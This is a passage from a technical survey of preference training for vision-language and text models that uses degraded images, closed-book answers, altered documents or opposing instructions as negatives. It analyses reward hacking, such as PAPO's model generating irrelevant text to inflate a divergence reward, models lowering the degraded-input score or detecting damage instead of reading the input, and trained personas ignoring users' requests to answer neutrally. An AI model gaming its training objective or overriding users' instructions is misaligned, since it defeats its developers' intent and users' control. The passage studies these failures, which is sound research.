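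| Rejected image | MDPO: responses with an absent object (%) | CHiP: responses with an absent object (%) | PEA-DPO: MMHalBench score | PEA-DPO: mentioned objects that are absent (%) | MCM-DPO: CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No image loss | 40.3 | 9.2 | 2.81 | 2.5 | – |
| Partial noise | – | 4.9 | – | – | 208.0 |
| Crop | 27.0 | 5.8 | 2.69 | 2.1 | 205.2 |
| Chosen 9% mask | – | – | 3.03 | 1.9 | – |
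| Random 30% mask | – | – | 2.64 | 2.8 | – |
| Rotation | – | 7.8 | 2.47 | 2.6 | 191.4 |
| Black | – | 9.4 | 2.90 | 2.4 | 200.4 |
| Unrelated photograph | 40.7 | 10.9 | – | – | 194.7 |

Lower is better in the columns with percentages, and higher is better in the other two.

In every column, the best result comes from an image that is only partly degraded. In CHiP, a black image or an unrelated photograph did no better than leaving out the image loss (top row), and an unrelated photograph did no better in MDPO either. (On MMHalBench, unrelated photographs did raise MDPO's score, from 2.36 without the image loss to 2.81.) So an input contrast with an easy negative can add an extra model run to every training step without reducing object hallucination.

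PEA-DPO found a different result for black images, which came second on MMHalBench, ahead of crops, rotation and random masks, although crops beat them on AMBER. In MCM-DPO, black images scored less than 8 CIDEr points below the best noise and 9 points above rotation. The explanations also conflict. CHiP says noise and crops work well because they keep much of the original picture, whereas Feng and colleagues say crops, rotation and random masks work less well because they keep too much of it. Part of the disagreement may be chance, since a gap of 0.21 on MMHalBench is a total of 20 points over 96 answers.

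Rotation did poorly in all three papers that tried it. Fu and colleagues suggest this is because rotating a picture greatly changes its visual tokens. A simpler reason is that a rotated green banana is still green, so the loss lowers the probability of a correct answer on a picture that supports it.

Noise is the easiest kind of damage to vary by degrees. CHiP did best at 500 steps, and Fu and colleagues think that fewer steps make the label ambiguous and more make the spoiled image too easy to spot. MCM-DPO did best at 700 steps (208.0) and worst at 300 (188.3), but scored only 4 points below its best at 1,000, so in that task too little noise did much more harm than too much. In the MCM-DPO paper, the row for unrelated photographs matches, on all four metrics, a row in another table for a version without some of the losses, so one of the two is probably a copying error.

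MDPO makes the rejected image "by randomly cropping less than 20% of the original image", which could mean that the crop keeps less than 20% of the image or removes less than 20%. Crops of 20% to 50% did worse, with 33.7% of responses mentioning objects that weren't in the image. This is evidence for stronger damage under the first reading and for milder damage under the second.

### Rewarding divergence during reinforcement learning

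*Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses input contrast in reinforcement learning. Its method, PAPO, extends GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the model writes several responses to each question and a program checks the final answers. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes the response's tokens more probable if this value is positive and less probable if it is negative.

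This reward never asks whether the model read the picture correctly. When Wang and colleagues examined 200 errors by a model trained with GRPO, 67% came from misreading the image, such as attaching a length to the wrong side of a triangle. PAPO therefore maximises

$$J_{\text{GRPO}} + \gamma\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[p_{\text{full}} \,\|\, p_{\text{mask}}\big] - \eta_1 H[p_{\text{full}}] - \eta_2 H[p_{\text{mask}}].$$

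*J*<sub>GRPO</sub> is the usual objective. *p*<sub>full</sub> and *p*<sub>mask</sub> are the model's predictions for the same response, given the whole image and given the image with 60% of its patches blacked out. *D*<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, and γ sets its weight. *H* is entropy, which is high when a prediction spreads over many tokens, and η₁ and η₂ set how strongly the objective penalises it.

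Unlike MDPO's image loss, the divergence term applies to every sampled response, including wrong ones. The paper estimates it as *r* − log *r* − 1, where *r* is the response's probability with the full image divided by its probability with the masked one. This estimate is zero when masking doesn't change the probability and positive otherwise, even if the full image made the response *less* likely. It also grows much faster than the log-ratio, reaching 94.4 at *r* = 100, where the log-ratio is 4.6. The accuracy reward is the only term that distinguishes useful dependence on the image from any other kind.

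The figures below are accuracies averaged over nine test scores. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that, among other changes, drops the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

| Model | Base method | Without PAPO (%) | With PAPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | GRPO | 47.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GRPO | 58.8 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | GRPO | 46.8 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | DAPO | 52.4 | 55.2 |
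| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | DAPO | 55.0 | 63.2 |

The image terms contributed about one point of the largest gain, in the last row. The 7B model's training collapsed under plain DAPO, but accuracy reached 62.3% when Wang and colleagues added only an entropy penalty, with no masked images. In the GRPO run with the same model, about 60% of the total gain came from one counting test, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%.

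The errors provide better evidence. Wang and colleagues took 60 questions that the GRPO model had got wrong by misreading the image. The PAPO model got about 40% of them right, misread the image again in 24%, and made some other kind of mistake in 25%.

#### When the divergence term takes over

A divergence has no upper limit, so a model can keep increasing it long after this stops being useful. The 3B model averaged 49.9% with γ at 0.02 but collapsed to 34.4% at 0.04. The 7B model collapsed at 0.02 without the entropy terms, and using a completely black image made the collapse come sooner.

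The collapsed model began its answers sensibly and then filled them with irrelevant words and numbers. GPT-4.1-mini rated its responses about 18% less related to the question than the GRPO model's. The divergence varied 8.4 times as much from token to token. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model learned to produce unpredictable text because such text scores well on the divergence term.

Entropy rose for both the full and the masked image as training collapsed, so PAPO penalises both. Penalising entropy on the masked image alone only delayed the collapse. Penalising it on the full image prevented the collapse and gave 61.1%, and penalising both gave 61.7%. A heavier penalty for drifting from the reference model also prevented it but gave 60.4%. Even with both entropy terms, training still collapsed at γ = 0.02 when the reference penalty was removed.

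In agreement with CHiP, blacking out the whole image gave PAPO's 3B model a lower score (48.5%) than blacking out 80% of it (48.9%), though still a higher one than GRPO alone. But random patches worked better than patches over the most prominent objects, whereas Feng and colleagues got their best results in PEA-DPO by choosing what to mask. The two comparisons differ in scale. PAPO hides 60% of the image, and a targeted mask that large tends to cover whole objects.

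### Widening the gap from the wrong end

All these objectives reward a difference between two scores, and a model can widen it by lowering the smaller score. Short answers leave little room to raise the larger one instead. In case A, "green" has probability 0.45 with the photograph. Raising that to 1 adds only 0.80 to its log-probability, which at β = 0.1 reduces MDPO's image loss from 0.69 to 0.65. On the degraded image, the log-probability can fall without limit, and making "green" about 22,000 times less likely there reduces the loss to 0.31. Long descriptions start from much lower probabilities, so they leave more room for improvement on the real image.

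PEA-DPO limits the incentive by capping it. Its image loss is

$$\max\big(0,\; 4.5 - [s(y_w \mid v) - s(y_w \mid v')]\big),$$

where *s* is the average log-probability per token, and once the gap reaches 4.5 the loss stops pushing. However, a gap of 4.5 means that the response is about 90 times as likely per token with the original as with a copy that lacks 9% of its area. Words like "of" hardly depend on the image at all, so a model that read both pictures properly would seldom come near that figure. The cap probably does less to restrain training than the low weight of 0.2 on this term. PEA-DPO's hallucination rates are among the lowest of the methods here that used LLaVA-1.5-7B, but most of its improvement on MMHalBench remained without the image loss (2.11 before training, 2.81 without that loss and 3.02 with it).

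Two ablations suggest that lowering the degraded score does harm. Wang and colleagues tested an MDPO variant with added terms that explicitly pushed down the rejected response and the chosen response on the degraded image. The share of responses mentioning an absent object was 29.3% when only the rejected response was pushed down and 34.7% when both were. In the C²-DPO experiments, Ko and colleagues removed the term that protects the preference on the degraded input. Qwen2-VL-2B's rate was then 3.5%, compared with 2.5% with DPO and 1.6% with the complete loss. LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate was 5.9% with both DPO and the unprotected version. These results are consistent with the model widening the gap by lowering the degraded score instead of raising the score on the original image, but neither paper reports how the trained models answer on degraded images.

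PAPO's collapse is the clearest case of a model becoming strange, and the strangeness spread from masked images to ordinary answers, presumably because the same weights produce both. PAPO seems to behave much more normally at its recommended settings. Wang and colleagues tested it at those settings by attaching pictures of pure noise to MMLU-Pro, a set of text-only questions. The 3B model scored 40.7% with PAPO and 39.3% with GRPO, while the 7B model scored 50.6% with PAPO and 50.8% with GRPO. An odd picture alone evidently does not disrupt these models, though their training used black patches rather than noise.

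The model could also learn to recognise the damage, giving a low score whenever it sees black patches or speckle, whatever the answer, and using no detail of the intact photograph. This would explain why black images do so badly in CHiP, and Fu and colleagues offer roughly that explanation. It also fits two earlier findings. Simple classifiers on a model's activations detect black images almost perfectly, and a model that Ahmed and colleagues trained to decline on blank images still answered when given the wrong image. But none of the papers on input contrast tests the explanation directly, and PEA-DPO's good result with black images counts against it. Unrelated photographs did worst in CHiP even though they aren't damaged. A rough check of whether the answer matches the scene would be enough to reject them, so black images and unrelated photographs may both do badly because the comparison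 is easy.

Recognising damage can even reintroduce a text-only rule. Suppose the degraded image is black and the model says so half the time, but makes the same remark about only one real photograph in 10,000. If training multiplies the weight of such remarks by 148 on every input, every other response becomes about 75 times less likely on the black image and about 1.5% less likely on the photograph, because probabilities must add up to 1. The gap in log-probability between the two inputs grows by 4.3 for "green", "yellow" and "brown" alike. The model is now more likely to report a black image, which is useful, but it has learned nothing about bananas. C²-DPO's middle term prevents this, since the chosen and rejected responses lose the same amount and the change cancels.

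A direct test would put a black patch on a part of the picture that is irrelevant to the question. The model's answers should get worse if it has learned to react to patches, but not if it has learned to look for the relevant detail. It would also help to train with one kind of damage and measure the gap with another.

Another option is to remove the clue. Luo and colleagues' edited images nearly do this, because an edited picture can look intact and still show something different. A stricter version gives each picture its own correct answer and trains in both directions, as text-only work can do with matched documents that have different answers. "Green" should then be more probable with the photograph of the green banana, and "yellow" with the photograph of the ripe one. Each picture serves once as the original and once as the rejected image, so a rule that only lowers the score on one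 of them can't satisfy both comparisons.

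## Negatives from missing or altered documents

Documents are easier to edit than photographs. Changing one word in a contract can change the right answer without leaving visible damage, so text-only models allow a cleaner test of whether training teaches a model to use its context. These models often have to answer a question or write a summary from a supplied document. When a model relies instead on what it memorised in training, researchers call the result a *closed-book* answer, the text equivalent of a blind response.

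Current models often answer questions when the document lacks the information needed. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, gave 39 models each question with two versions of a document, one that supported the answer and one that lacked the key information. Thirty-four models answered from the insufficient version more often than they declined to answer from the sufficient one. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, Qwen3.6-27B answered 56.6% of questions when the document was insufficient and declined only 2.1% when it was sufficient.

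### When the memorised answer is right

Closed-book answers, like blind responses, are easy to generate, but they make bad negatives when they are correct. In the earlier World Cup example, the document lists three Argentine victories, so training against "Two" makes sense. If the document were older and listed only two, "Two" would be correct.

Dropping pairs whose two answers are identical, as SeVa does, doesn't solve this. Suppose a question has one short correct answer and the closed-book answer is correct. If the model gives the same answer with the document, the filter drops the pair. If it gives a different answer, the filter keeps the pair, with the wrong answer labeled as preferred and the correct one as rejected.

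Closed-book answers are often correct. *ParamMute* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) asked a model questions from six standard datasets, several times each and without the documents, and kept the questions where one answer came up at least half the time. Two larger models then judged whether that answer conflicted with the document. Of the 31,626 questions in the final set, 77% had a closed-book answer that agreed with the document, ranging from 30% for news articles to 88% for trivia. Keeping only consistent answers probably favours correct ones, so the share is likely to be lower among all closed-book answers.

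One way to avoid using correct closed-book answers as negatives is to check whether each answer is correct. *RPO* (Yan, Liu and Ling, 2025) collects a model's answers with and without retrieved documents and keeps a pair only if exactly one answer is correct. The correct answer becomes the chosen one, even if the model answered from memory and a poor document led to the wrong answer. This method needs a known answer to every question.

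### SCOPE: mixing two models token by token

Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE*, avoid using whole closed-book responses. Their method turns tables into sentences and summarises articles, in three steps:

1. Fine-tune a pre-trained model on half of the training examples, each of which pairs a document or table with a text written by a person.
2. For each example in the other half, write a negative one token at a time. With probability 1 − α, draw the next token from the fine-tuned model, which sees the document. With probability α, draw it from the original pre-trained model, which sees only the negative written so far.
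3. Train the fine-tuned model with DPO, using the human text as the chosen response and the mixed text as the rejected one. The document is present for both.

The *mixing rate* α controls how far the negative departs from the document. In one example, the document is a table that lists Daniel Henry Chamberlain as the 76th governor of South Carolina, who took office in December 1874. With α at 0, the generated sentence gives these facts correctly. At 0.1, it adds that he was the first governor elected by popular vote, which the table does not support. At 0.5, it lists him as the 7th governor, taking office in 1974. At 0.9, the output is a string of Latin species names.

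Duong and colleagues describe the tokens as coming mainly from the fine-tuned model, but the best results came with α between 0.4 and 0.6, where about half the tokens come from the model without the document. Even then, the negative usually stays near the topic because both models continue the same text.

The table below compares SCOPE with ordinary fine-tuning on all the examples, using Llama-2-7B. The faithfulness scores come from separate models that judge whether the source supports the text. Overlap measures how much wording the text shares with the human version.

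| Task | Faithfulness: ordinary | Faithfulness: SCOPE | Overlap: ordinary | Overlap: SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToTTo (Wikipedia tables) | 46.4 | 51.9 | – | – |
| E2E (restaurant data) | 92.6 | 94.6 | 41.8 | 38.7 |
| FeTaQA (questions about tables) | 39.1 | 43.0 | 39.7 | 39.0 |
| WebNLG (linked facts) | 79.4 | 83.4 | 48.4 | 48.2 |
| SAMSum (chat summaries) | 80.7 | 83.7 | 45.2 | 42.2 |
| XSum (news summaries) | 56.3 | 65.1 | 34.9 | 27.6 |
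| PubMed (medical summaries) | 46.9 | 58.2 | 24.6 | 24.0 |

Faithfulness rose on every task for this model, but for the 13-billion-parameter version it fell on E2E, from 93.4 to 91.6. Context-aware decoding, which subtracts the predictions made without the document, left the ToTTo score almost unchanged. Five people compared 125 pairs of table descriptions and judged SCOPE's more faithful in 40.0% of cases and the ordinary model's in 15.2%, with the rest tied.

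Some of SCOPE's gain on news summaries comes from copying. Duong and colleagues observe that it tends to quote parts of the article. In one example, the ordinary model wrote a readable summary of a football manager's comments but invented a 2–0 scoreline, and it scored 4.0 out of 100 for faithfulness. SCOPE's summary scored 86.5, though it strings together quoted words and says the manager "hurts" to be "ashamed". Copying is easier than summarising, but it isn't a shortcut in the sense used so far, because it does use the document.

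### Why the mixing rate matters

When α was low, both the chosen and rejected texts became less probable during DPO, and the model began to repeat itself. Duong and colleagues attribute this to negatives that are too similar to good outputs, a condition that earlier work linked to likelihood displacement.

The formula for the DPO optimum suggests another cause. At α = 0, the negatives come from the fine-tuned model with the document in view, so the contrast reflects only the differences between human and machine writing, not the effect of a missing document. With β at 1, the optimum would be the human distribution. SCOPE uses a β of 0.1, which raises the ratio between the two distributions to the tenth power. If people are 20% more likely than the model to write a certain text, its weight grows about sixfold, rather than by the 20% that would match human writing.

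When α was high, the negatives were so easy to reject that the model learned little and its scores returned to those of ordinary fine-tuning. This resembles the finding that partly degraded images usually make better negatives than black ones. Even at the best α, people wrote the chosen texts and machines wrote the rejected ones, so the model could have learned the style shortcuts described earlier. Repeating the DPO stage without the documents would show how much of the gain depends on the documents.

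*RAC* (Kebir, Guigue and colleagues, 2026) reuses the method to train a search system to ask clarifying questions that its documents can answer. Its negatives come from a model fine-tuned to write clarifying questions from the user's query alone, instead of from the raw pre-trained model. On one validation set, this change raised the questions' faithfulness score from 50.8 to 52.4 and their coverage of the passages' content from 50.7 to 55.8. Kebir and colleagues explain that the raw model's text often did not look like a clarifying question. With the new negatives, the system can't rely as much on format to tell the preferred response from the negative.

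### Context-DPO: rejecting the real-world fact

Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, construct the closed-book answer instead of sampling it. They start with Wikidata facts about subjects that have popular Wikipedia pages, because a model probably remembers those facts. GPT-4 writes a passage containing the true facts, and a program then replaces them with false ones.

In one example, the altered passage describes the English footballer Bobby Moore as an American and names Željko Komšić as the leader of the United States. The question is who is head of state of the country where Moore holds citizenship. The chosen response gives Komšić, based on the passage, and the rejected response gives Charles III, based on the real facts. Both responses come from sentence templates, so they differ in their facts but hardly in style.

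This ensures that the rejected response is never a refusal and always contradicts the altered document, which sampling doesn't guarantee. But it doesn't check whether the model would have given that response. If the model would have answered differently about Bobby Moore, the pair corrects a mistake the model doesn't make.

The results below are the percentage of single-fact questions that each model answered according to the altered document.

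| Model | Before | Fine-tuned on chosen responses | Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.5 | 63.2 | 92.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 35.8 | 36.9 | 69.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3 | 39.4 | 78.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 24.0 | 24.8 | 74.3 |

Fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone had almost no effect, so the improvement depends on preference training with negatives. Memorising the training answers can't explain the improvement, because it carried over to altered documents from Natural Questions, a separate dataset of real search queries, where Llama-2-7B rose from 50.8% to 88.9%.

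A model could still learn a weaker shortcut, preferring whichever answer its memory makes less likely, because in every training pair the chosen answer is false in the real world and the rejected one is true. Bi and colleagues checked for damage with TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and scores moved by about two points at most. But those questions come without documents, and the model might avoid remembered answers only when a document is present. The relevant test would use unaltered documents that agree with the model's memory, where avoiding the remembered answer would be a mistake. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not extensively validated the method in ordinary retrieval.

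### Better answers with less attention to the document

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, tested a model on both kinds of document. They studied *on-policy distillation*, in which a small student model writes an answer and a larger teacher model gives its probabilities for the next token at each position. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Both models see the same question and document, and the method uses no negatives from degraded inputs.

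The student was Qwen3-4B, and the questions came from QASPER, a dataset of questions about natural language processing papers. For each test question, Xu and colleagues made a second version of the paper, changing the fact that determines the answer and every mention that depends on it. They call it *evidence bypass* when a model answers correctly from the original paper and gives the same answer from the altered one.

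| Measurement (%) | Before | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on original documents | 49.0 | 52.4 |
| Correct on altered documents | 44.5 | 39.2 |
| Evidence bypass | 20.1 | 35.8 |
| Correctly declines when the evidence is deleted | 22.0 | 14.4 |

Testing only on the original documents would have suggested that the training worked. Accuracy also rose on paraphrased documents, from 48.7% to 51.9%, so the student hadn't simply become sensitive to edited text. The bypass rates before and after training cover slightly different questions, because each counts only those that the model first answered correctly. This doesn't affect the fall in accuracy on altered documents.

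Distillation raised bypass most on questions where the student already favoured the original answer without the document. The increase was 20 percentage points in the quarter of questions where this preference was strongest and 5 points in the quarter where it was weakest.

Higher accuracy on ordinary documents is also the usual evidence that training with degraded-input negatives works. A model trained to reject closed-book answers could likewise become more accurate on ordinary documents while relying less on them. The experiment shows only that the usual test would not detect this, not that it happens.

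### Why one document per question is not enough

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the structure of the data. Suppose each training question *q*<sub>i</sub> comes with one document *D*<sub>i</sub>, and a model that reads the documents gives answers with probabilities *p*<sub>read</sub>(*a* | *q*<sub>i</sub>, *D*<sub>i</sub>). Now define a model that ignores documents:

$$p_{\text{mem}}(a \mid q_i) = p_{\text{read}}(a \mid q_i, D_i).$$

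This second model has memorised the reader's answer to each question. The two models give identical outputs on every training example, so no loss computed from those outputs can distinguish them. Their outputs differ only when someone changes the document.

The same substitution applies to DPO with closed-book negatives, because its loss never involves the input without the document. The argument doesn't prove that a real model will memorise answers, since reading the document may be easier to learn than thousands of separate answers. But the loss doesn't require reading, so if the model does learn to read, that is because of the model and the training process.

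Adding a second document that supports a different answer breaks the tie. A model that ignores the documents must give both versions the same probabilities, *p*<sub>0</sub> for the first answer and *p*<sub>1</sub> for the second, and these add up to at most 1. Its average loss is therefore

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}(\log p_0 + \log p_1) \ge \log 2 \approx 0.69,$$

with equality when both are one half. A reader can bring the loss to zero. If the memoriser always gives a single answer, it gets at most one of the two documents right.

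### Training on matched documents

Xu and colleagues use such counterfactual pairs to repair the distillation. Each question appears with both documents, and the student learns from the teacher on each. An extra loss compares the two answers under each document:

$$\sum_{b \in \{0,1\}} \max\big(0,\; m - s(a_b \mid q, D_b) + s(a_{1-b} \mid q, D_b)\big).$$

Here *a*<sub>b</sub> is the answer that document *D*<sub>b</sub> supports, *s* is the average log-probability per token, and *m* is a margin of 0.2. Each answer is preferred under one document and rejected under the other, so a model that favours one answer regardless of the document can't satisfy both comparisons.

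| Training on QASPER, Qwen3-4B | Original documents (%) | Altered documents (%) | Evidence bypass (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 44.5 | 20.1 |
| Distillation, original documents | 52.4 | 39.2 | 35.8 |
| Distillation, both documents | 52.1 | 38.5 | 27.2 |
| Distillation, both documents and the extra loss | 51.9 | 42.7 | 25.9 |

Adding altered documents without the extra loss reduced bypass, so the student gave the old answer less often, but it did not raise accuracy on those documents. With the extra loss, the student recovered 66% of the accuracy on altered documents that it had lost during distillation. Across two datasets and two student sizes, the recovery ranged from 54% to 66%, and the students kept 80% to 85% of their gains on original documents. They still did worse on altered documents than they had before any training.

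Giving the teacher the exact passage that determines the answer worked better still, with 60.6% on original documents and 52.6% on altered ones. This requires someone to mark the passage in every training document. Matched documents also take work, but *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) already provides an original and an altered document for each question, with the answer that each supports.

Using an altered document has an advantage over using a missing one. Huang and colleagues apply input contrast to text, penalising the model unless the log-ratio of the correct answer's probability with the document to its probability without it exceeds a margin. Since the probability with the document can't exceed 1, reaching a margin of 1 requires a probability of 0.37 or less without it. A model that already knew the answer would therefore have to become less sure of a correct fact. The matched-document loss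 never scores an answer without a document, so it doesn't create this pressure directly.

### Features of the documents themselves

A model trained with documents can still learn to rely on some kinds more than others for the wrong reasons. Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026), in *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, measured how well features such as a document's length, fluency and similarity to the question predicted whether a model would answer correctly from it. Supervised fine-tuning made models more likely to use short, fluent documents that resembled the question, but it did not make the models more accurate.

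DPO then strengthened Llama-3.1-8B's preference for documents that resemble the question, but undid that preference in Llama-3.2-1B. Wangsajaya and colleagues attribute this difference to the preference data. In the 8B model's data, the average similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.192 for chosen examples and 0.161 for rejected ones. In the 1B model's data, the averages were 0.158 and 0.150, a gap about a quarter as large. They conclude that DPO can amplify whatever features differ between the chosen and rejected examples.

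The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. The two models also differ in size and earlier training, and the pattern was less consistent on a claim-checking task. One of the differences may also come largely from a few very strange texts, because the rejected examples for the 8B model averaged −166 on a readability scale where ordinary prose usually scores between 0 and 100.

Zhang and colleagues found a related problem when they trained models to answer if the documents contained the answer and decline otherwise. If the answerable and unanswerable examples came from different datasets, the models could learn to recognise the dataset instead of checking for the answer. Editing one fact in an otherwise identical document removes most clues to the dataset, because the length, style and source stay the same.

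## Negatives from missing or opposing instructions

An instruction such as "be harmless" affects a model only while it is in the prompt. Several methods try to make the behaviour permanent by training on preference pairs. The chosen response comes from a prompt that contains the good instruction. The rejected response comes from a prompt that either omits the instruction or replaces it with a bad one, such as "be harmful", depending on the method. The training prompt contains the user's question but neither instruction.

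Because of that last step, the risk with instructions is that the model learns a different general habit from the one the engineer wants. With photographs, the engineer wants the model to look at the picture, so the risk is that it learns a rule based only on the wording of the response.

The two designs also produce different negatives. Without the instruction, the model gives its ordinary answer, which may be good. With a bad instruction, it may give an answer it would almost never give otherwise. Nam and Jeong objected to distorted images for the same reason.

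### RLCD

Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *RLCD*, used opposing instructions to train LLaMA-7B, a base model with no chat training. The name stands for reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation, and the method has five steps:

1. Take a conversation that ends where the assistant should reply, and make two copies. In the positive copy, the last label reads "Assistant (harmless response):". In the negative copy, it reads "Assistant (harmful response):".
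2. Sample one response from each copy.
3. Label the response from the positive copy as preferred, without scoring either one.
4. Train a preference model on these pairs, so that it gives preferred responses higher scores.
5. Use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting from the original model.

In one conversation, a user wanted to make an insulting claim about someone. The positive response called this a bad idea that could have serious consequences, and the negative one began "By all means, please do".

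Yang and colleagues wanted the two prompts to differ in the quality of interest but otherwise look as alike as possible, since any other difference between the prompts can also affect the responses and therefore the labels. They found that this similarity often deserved more attention than the strength of the contrast, because the method amplified even small hints in the prompts.

The RLCD experiments covered three tasks, with about 40,000 starting prompts for each: replying harmlessly in offensive conversations, giving helpful answers, and outlining stories. Either LLaMA-7B or LLaMA-30B wrote the response pairs, but the model being trained was always LLaMA-7B. The experiments compared RLCD with RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) and context distillation. RLAIF samples both responses from the same prompt and has a language model score them, while context distillation is supervised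 fine-tuning on the positive responses alone. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred RLCD's output.

| Pairs written by | RLCD compared with | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Story outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | RLAIF | 84.8 | 85.4 | 78.5 |
| LLaMA-7B | Context distillation | 69.7 | 89.5 | 71.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | RLAIF | 60.3 | 47.8 | 35.9 |
| LLaMA-30B | Context distillation | 64.5 | 74.9 | 62.2 |

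Human raters saw smaller differences. On harmlessness with the 7B pairs, they rated RLCD and context distillation almost equally (4.51 and 4.49 on a scale where 4.5 is a tie). On helpfulness, they clearly preferred RLCD (5.73 to 3.27). This gap doesn't measure the effect of the negatives alone, because context distillation also uses supervised training instead of reinforcement learning.

RLCD's advantage over RLAIF depended on small models being poor judges of responses. When Yang and colleagues kept the same pairs but had LLaMA-7B relabel them by scoring, GPT-4 preferred the original RLCD to the relabeled version on harmlessness 86.0% of the time. When LLaMA-30B did the relabeling, that fell to 54.6%, and GPT-4 preferred the relabeled version on story outlines. Current models are far better judges than LLaMA-30B, so getting labels without a judge is a weaker reason to use opposing prompts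 than it was in 2023.

### What followed RLCD

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, kept the opposing prompts but replaced the preference model and reinforcement learning with DPO. Their method, DLMA, also checks the labels. For a question *q*, with *y*<sub>+</sub> from the good instruction and *y*<sub>−</sub> from the bad one, it computes

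$$R = \log\frac{p(y_+ \mid \text{good}, q)}{p(y_+ \mid \text{bad}, q)} - \log\frac{p(y_- \mid \text{good}, q)}{p(y_- \mid \text{bad}, q)}.$$

Each term is a log-ratio with the two instructions in place of the full and degraded inputs. DLMA keeps *R* within limits and uses it as the margin by which training should separate the two responses, so doubtful pairs get a small margin.

Many pairs were doubtful. On the safety questions in PKU-SafeRLHF, GPT-4 preferred the positive response in only 35% of pairs with *R* between 0 and 10, compared with 80% of pairs with *R* above 30, though some of the remaining pairs may have been ties. With Llama2-7B, GPT-4 preferred DLMA's answers to RLCD's by 43% to 25%. It also preferred DLMA's answers with the margin to those without it, by 30% to 17%.

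DLMA's answers also beat those of Llama2-7B with the good instruction still in its prompt, 47% to 18%, although that same prompted model wrote all the positive responses. This may be because, as the formula for the DPO optimum suggests, training on a contrast can exaggerate the difference between two prompts, so the trained model can go further than the good instruction does.

RLCD had mixed results on a model that already had chat training. In *PopAlign*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train Yi-6B-Chat on responses that a 34-billion-parameter model gave to RLCD's prompts. They measured how often a GPT-based judge preferred each model to one trained with their own method. RLCD raised this score from 36.0 to 47.2 for helpfulness but lowered it from 48.4 to 35.9 for harmlessness.

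The bad instruction in that experiment asked for responses that were both unhelpful and harmful. A chat model might well refuse, which is unhelpful but harmless, and training against refusals would make the model less safe. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, using refusals as negatives was the same mistake as using "the image is black" as a negative.

Opposing instructions have since spread to other kinds of training. STIC uses "bad" prompts of the same design for image descriptions, and later methods use opposing instructions to score individual tokens or compute steering vectors.

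### Open Character Training

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) left out the good instruction instead of adding a bad one. They wrote a *constitution* for each of eleven personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and deliberately harmful ones. Each constitution is a list of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".

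Maiya and colleagues had a teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, answer questions with the constitution in its prompt, and used its answers as the chosen responses. The student (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B or Gemma 3 4B) answered the same questions without the constitution, and its answers became the rejected responses. The researchers then trained the student with DPO at β = 0.1, adding a small term that raises the chosen response's probability and a penalty for drift.

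Many of these negatives have nothing wrong with them. For example, the untrained Llama model responds to a request for a haiku with a conventional one about snow and moonlight. If that poem were used as a negative for the humorous persona, it would only show the model what to move away from.

A second stage used supervised fine-tuning, with no negatives. The training data were 10,000 reflections the newly trained model wrote on its own character and 2,000 conversations it had with itself.

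Maiya and colleagues tested how robust the characters were by having the original model answer a question in its usual voice and then asking the trained model to "Tell me more". A classifier predicted the persona from the trained model's answer. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, is high when it finds most examples of each persona and rarely assigns that persona to other examples. The table also shows how often a judge found the fully trained model more coherent than two alternatives.

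| Measurement | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona F1 after DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Persona F1 after both stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than the constitution in a prompt (%) | 89.2 | 93.4 | 56.5 |
| More coherent than steering vectors (%) | 78.4 | 94.4 | 82.1 |

The second stage, which had no negatives, accounts for much of the persistence. Another test added instructions to drop the role-play or answer neutrally. Models with only a constitution in their prompt often went back to sounding like a standard assistant, while the trained models mostly stayed in character. This shows that training changed their default behaviour, but it also means they ignored a user's plain request for a neutral tone.

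Maiya and colleagues report little effect on general ability except with the harmful persona. But Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, fell by about seven points with each of the two benign personas they checked.

### Two prompts and two models

In these pairs, the chosen and rejected responses differ in which model wrote them as well as in the instruction. A student could lower the DPO loss by copying GLM's sentence length, formatting and frequently used phrases, much as the search models learned to recognise machine-written documents.

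Without the extra terms, a student trained to the DPO optimum at β = 1 would imitate everything about the teacher. At β = 0.1, it would exaggerate every difference between the two, including differences that have nothing to do with the constitution. The extra terms and short training keep the real student far from this optimum.

The students did learn the individual personas, since a classifier could not tell a sarcastic model from a poetic one if both had only learned to write like GLM. Other results are harder to attribute. The average rank correlation between the three students' preferences among about 150 character traits rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. The constitution may have caused this convergence, but the students also shared a teacher. GLM 4.5 Air also judged the traits and the coherence comparisons, and Maiya and colleagues acknowledge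 that using models as judges could introduce bias and circularity.

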